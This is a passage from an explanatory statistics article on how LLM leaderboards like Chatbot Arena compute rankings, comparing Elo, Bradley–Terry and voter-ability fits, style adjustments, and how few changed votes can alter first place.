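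A larger test suggests that the update step, K, usually has a small effect on a whole ranking. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) used Elo to rate 9,789 items from the PLURIHARMS dataset, then compared the order with human ratings on 45.6 million pairs. With ten shuffles, agreement was 78.0% at K = 8, 78.8% at K = 32 and just under 79.0% at K = 64. Doubling K had exactly the same effect as halving the rating scale, as the theory predicts. The lowest and highest agreement differ by less than one percentage point, which is still about 430,000 pairs. The test does not show whether the top item changed.

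Shuffling also hides real changes in strength. Suppose a company replaces a model halfway through 2,000 near-even matches, and the new version is 100 points stronger. In a single chronological pass at K = 4, the rating would rise by almost the full 100 points by the end, although noise would typically leave it off by 19 points. Random orders mix the two versions' results, so the average rating across shuffles ends about 50 points too low for the new version, however many shuffles the analyst runs. A batch fit to all 2,000 matches has the same problem.

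### Does it help to model the voters?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, replaced the sequential updates with a likelihood fit. Their basic version, m-ELO, is the Bradley–Terry fit under another name. The full version also estimates an ability θ for each voter:

P(A beats B, according to voter k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k(R_A − R_B)))

A voter with a large θ usually prefers the higher-rated model. If θ is zero, the votes contain no information about the models, and if it is negative, the voter tends to prefer the lower-rated one. Votes from someone with a large θ also move the ratings further during the fit, much as if each voter had their own K.

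Reversing the sign of every rating and every voter's ability θ would leave the predictions unchanged, so the data alone can't determine which end of the ranking is the top. Liu and colleagues solve this by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most people vote sensibly.

They used Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023 and kept only voters with at least 50 votes. This left 42 people, 20 models and 4,321 votes, from an original 33,000 conversations. The ordinary Elo ratings that they used for comparison were averages over 1,000 shuffles. Their prediction results were:

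| Method | Squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, averaged over shuffles | 0.1238 ± 0.0031 | 0.749 |
| m-ELO | 0.1234 ± 0.0029 | 0.750 |
| am-ELO | 0.1208 ± 0.0034 | 0.758 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen win receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. Replacing averaged Elo with a likelihood fit made almost no difference. Modelling the voters helped a little more, but it reduced squared error by about as much as the stated variation.

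Liu and colleagues tested stability by altering some voters' choices in four ways and recalculating the rankings. They measured inconsistency as the share of model pairs whose order changed. For three of the four kinds of alteration, am-ELO reduced inconsistency to about 30% of its level under ordinary Elo or m-ELO. The fourth kind, which turned votes into ties, barely affected any method's ranking.

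The gain in stability therefore came from identifying unreliable voters. The comparison does not measure how much less stable the rankings from a single sequential pass would have been, because it averaged out the effect of match order.

The three methods agreed closely on the top models and disagreed mainly in the middle of the table. Ordinary Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, but both likelihood fits ranked Vicuna higher. Liu and colleagues think the likelihood fits were right, because Koala owed much of its record to wins over weak models. The evidence for this is mixed. Vicuna won 24% of its decisive matches against stronger models, compared with Koala's 18%, but Koala did better against weaker models (71% to 61%) and won their direct matches 10 to 9.

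This method would be hard to apply to every voter in a public arena. The 2023–24 Arena log has an average of about three votes on fixed pairs per voter identifier, far too few to estimate a person's ability.

### Settings that remain in a batch fit

Arena no longer has to choose K, but it still has to decide how much old votes should count, and that setting is the closest equivalent of K. In near-even matches at K = 4, half of a model's rating comes from its last 120 votes, which is about a day's voting for a model as popular as Carbon. A batch fit can draw on a much longer period, for example by using the last six months of votes or by halving a vote's weight every three months.

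An analyst could use forward chaining to choose how much vote history to include. The analyst would fit the ratings on several time windows that all end on June 30, predict July's votes with each fit, and repeat this for later months. The test votes have to be the same for every window.

Arena sometimes excludes older votes for a single model. Since 12 July 2026, according to Arena, Claude Fable 5's scores on four specialised leaderboards have included only votes from 1 July onwards. A prediction test could check whether the excluded votes still help to predict new ones.

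Arena's published formulas also allow a penalty on extreme strengths. With the penalty, the fit minimises the log loss plus λ times a measure of the strengths' size, such as the sum of their squares. Suppose a model wins all three of its matches against average opponents. With λ = 0.5 and squared strengths, its best-fitting strength is 153 points above average instead of infinite. A model with 62 wins in 100 such matches would only drop from 85 points to 82 under the same penalty.

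A strong penalty could change first place when the leaders have different numbers of votes. Carbon had about a seventh as many votes as Argon, so the penalty would pull Carbon's score down more than Argon's. To choose λ, the analyst could try several values and use each to predict later votes, including votes for new models that had few at the cutoff. Without those models, the test would provide little information about λ.

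Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model when fitting its ratings, but also suggested dropping ties. An analyst could try tie weights between these two options and test the resulting ratings on later votes that had a winner. Counting ties also narrows the rating gaps, so the analyst would need to refit the scale that converts gaps into win probabilities for each weight. To test predictions of ties, the analyst would need a model that gives ties their own probability, such as Davidson's.

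In July 2025 Arena strengthened its existing filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and in September it added a filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Comparing filters takes more care, because if an analyst also applied each one to the test votes, a filter could win by removing votes that are hard to predict, even if it made the ranking worse. The analyst should test the ranking from each filter on the same set of later votes, chosen in advance.

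LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package makes such comparisons practical because it prepares a dataset once and can then fit many versions of the ranking to it.

### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. The Bradley–Terry model can include these differences as extra terms in the regression, which is one reason Arena's *FAQ* gives for using it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the original version, with terms for answer length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The measure of length is

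(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

which LMSYS then normalised. An extra 20 words therefore count for much more when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. For two equally strong models, a difference of one unit in the normalised measure would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for the three kinds of formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031.

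The adjustment moved many models but not the overall leader:

| Model | Overall rank | Overall rank, adjusted | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (27 August version) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

On hard prompts, the number of models in first place rose from one to three after the adjustment. Models share a rank when the uncertainty in their scores is too large to separate them, so the tie doesn't mean that Claude's or Gemini's score had passed ChatGPT's.

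Arena later added emoji counts and the tone of each answer. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI uses a similar method on its own leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes an adjustment for loading time, since an answer may lose votes for appearing slowly.

Correcting for the order of the answers has changed which model ranks first. *OSCAR* (2026) analysed judgements by AI models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks. Claude-v1 ranked first when the fit ignored which answer the judge saw first. Including that order in the fit put GPT-4 first, which matched the ranking from human votes.

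To test whether style terms improve prediction, an analyst can estimate them from earlier votes, apply them to the answers in later matches, and compare the log loss with and without them. But a lower loss would not settle whether to adjust the leaderboard. Length can predict votes because people are impressed by long answers, or because a long answer often contains a useful explanation. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and suggests randomised trials. Adjustment also changes what the score measures, from which model people prefer to which model they would prefer if the measured style were the same.

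### Changing a few votes

Small changes in the data can change first place without any change of method. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to confirm the result. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the approach to votes that are added or reversed. These are the smallest changes that each paper found to be enough to replace the leader:

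| Dataset | Votes | Removed, 2025 paper | Removed, 2026 paper | Reversed, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two papers' results differ most on WebDev Arena, where one needed ten times as many removals as the other to change first place. Both papers use approximate searches, so the number of removals each reports is enough, but a smaller number might be too. MT-Bench is clearly more robust than the other datasets. The 2025 paper suggests that this is due to MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully chosen questions, but MT-Bench also had only six models to separate.

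Statistically tied leaders should be easy to reverse, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test. For two neighbouring models at a chosen place in each ranking, the lower one had to move ahead by more than the uncertainty in both scores. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena data, the number of removals needed to reverse the models in 22nd and 23rd place rose from 2 to 19.

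These are worst cases. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 votes at random, the ranking hardly moved, but reversing 30 carefully selected votes changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. The worst case matters because a dishonest group might try to produce it. The researchers suggest that platforms delay updates or collect more votes when a result depends on very few.

Removing an entire model had a much larger effect. In the Chatbot Arena data, the most influential model took part in 6.2% of the votes. Removing it changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten positions, and put different models in five of the top ten places.

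Sequential Elo gives recent votes the kind of influence that these searches look for in a batch fit. Suppose a leading model has 4,000 near-even votes and then loses to a much weaker model that it had a 95% chance of beating. This loss would lower its score by about 0.2 points in a batch fit, but in sequential Elo it would lower the score by 3.8 points at K = 4 and 30 points at K = 32, though the effect fades as the model plays more matches. At K = 4, two such losses at the end of the sequence would erase a 7-point lead.
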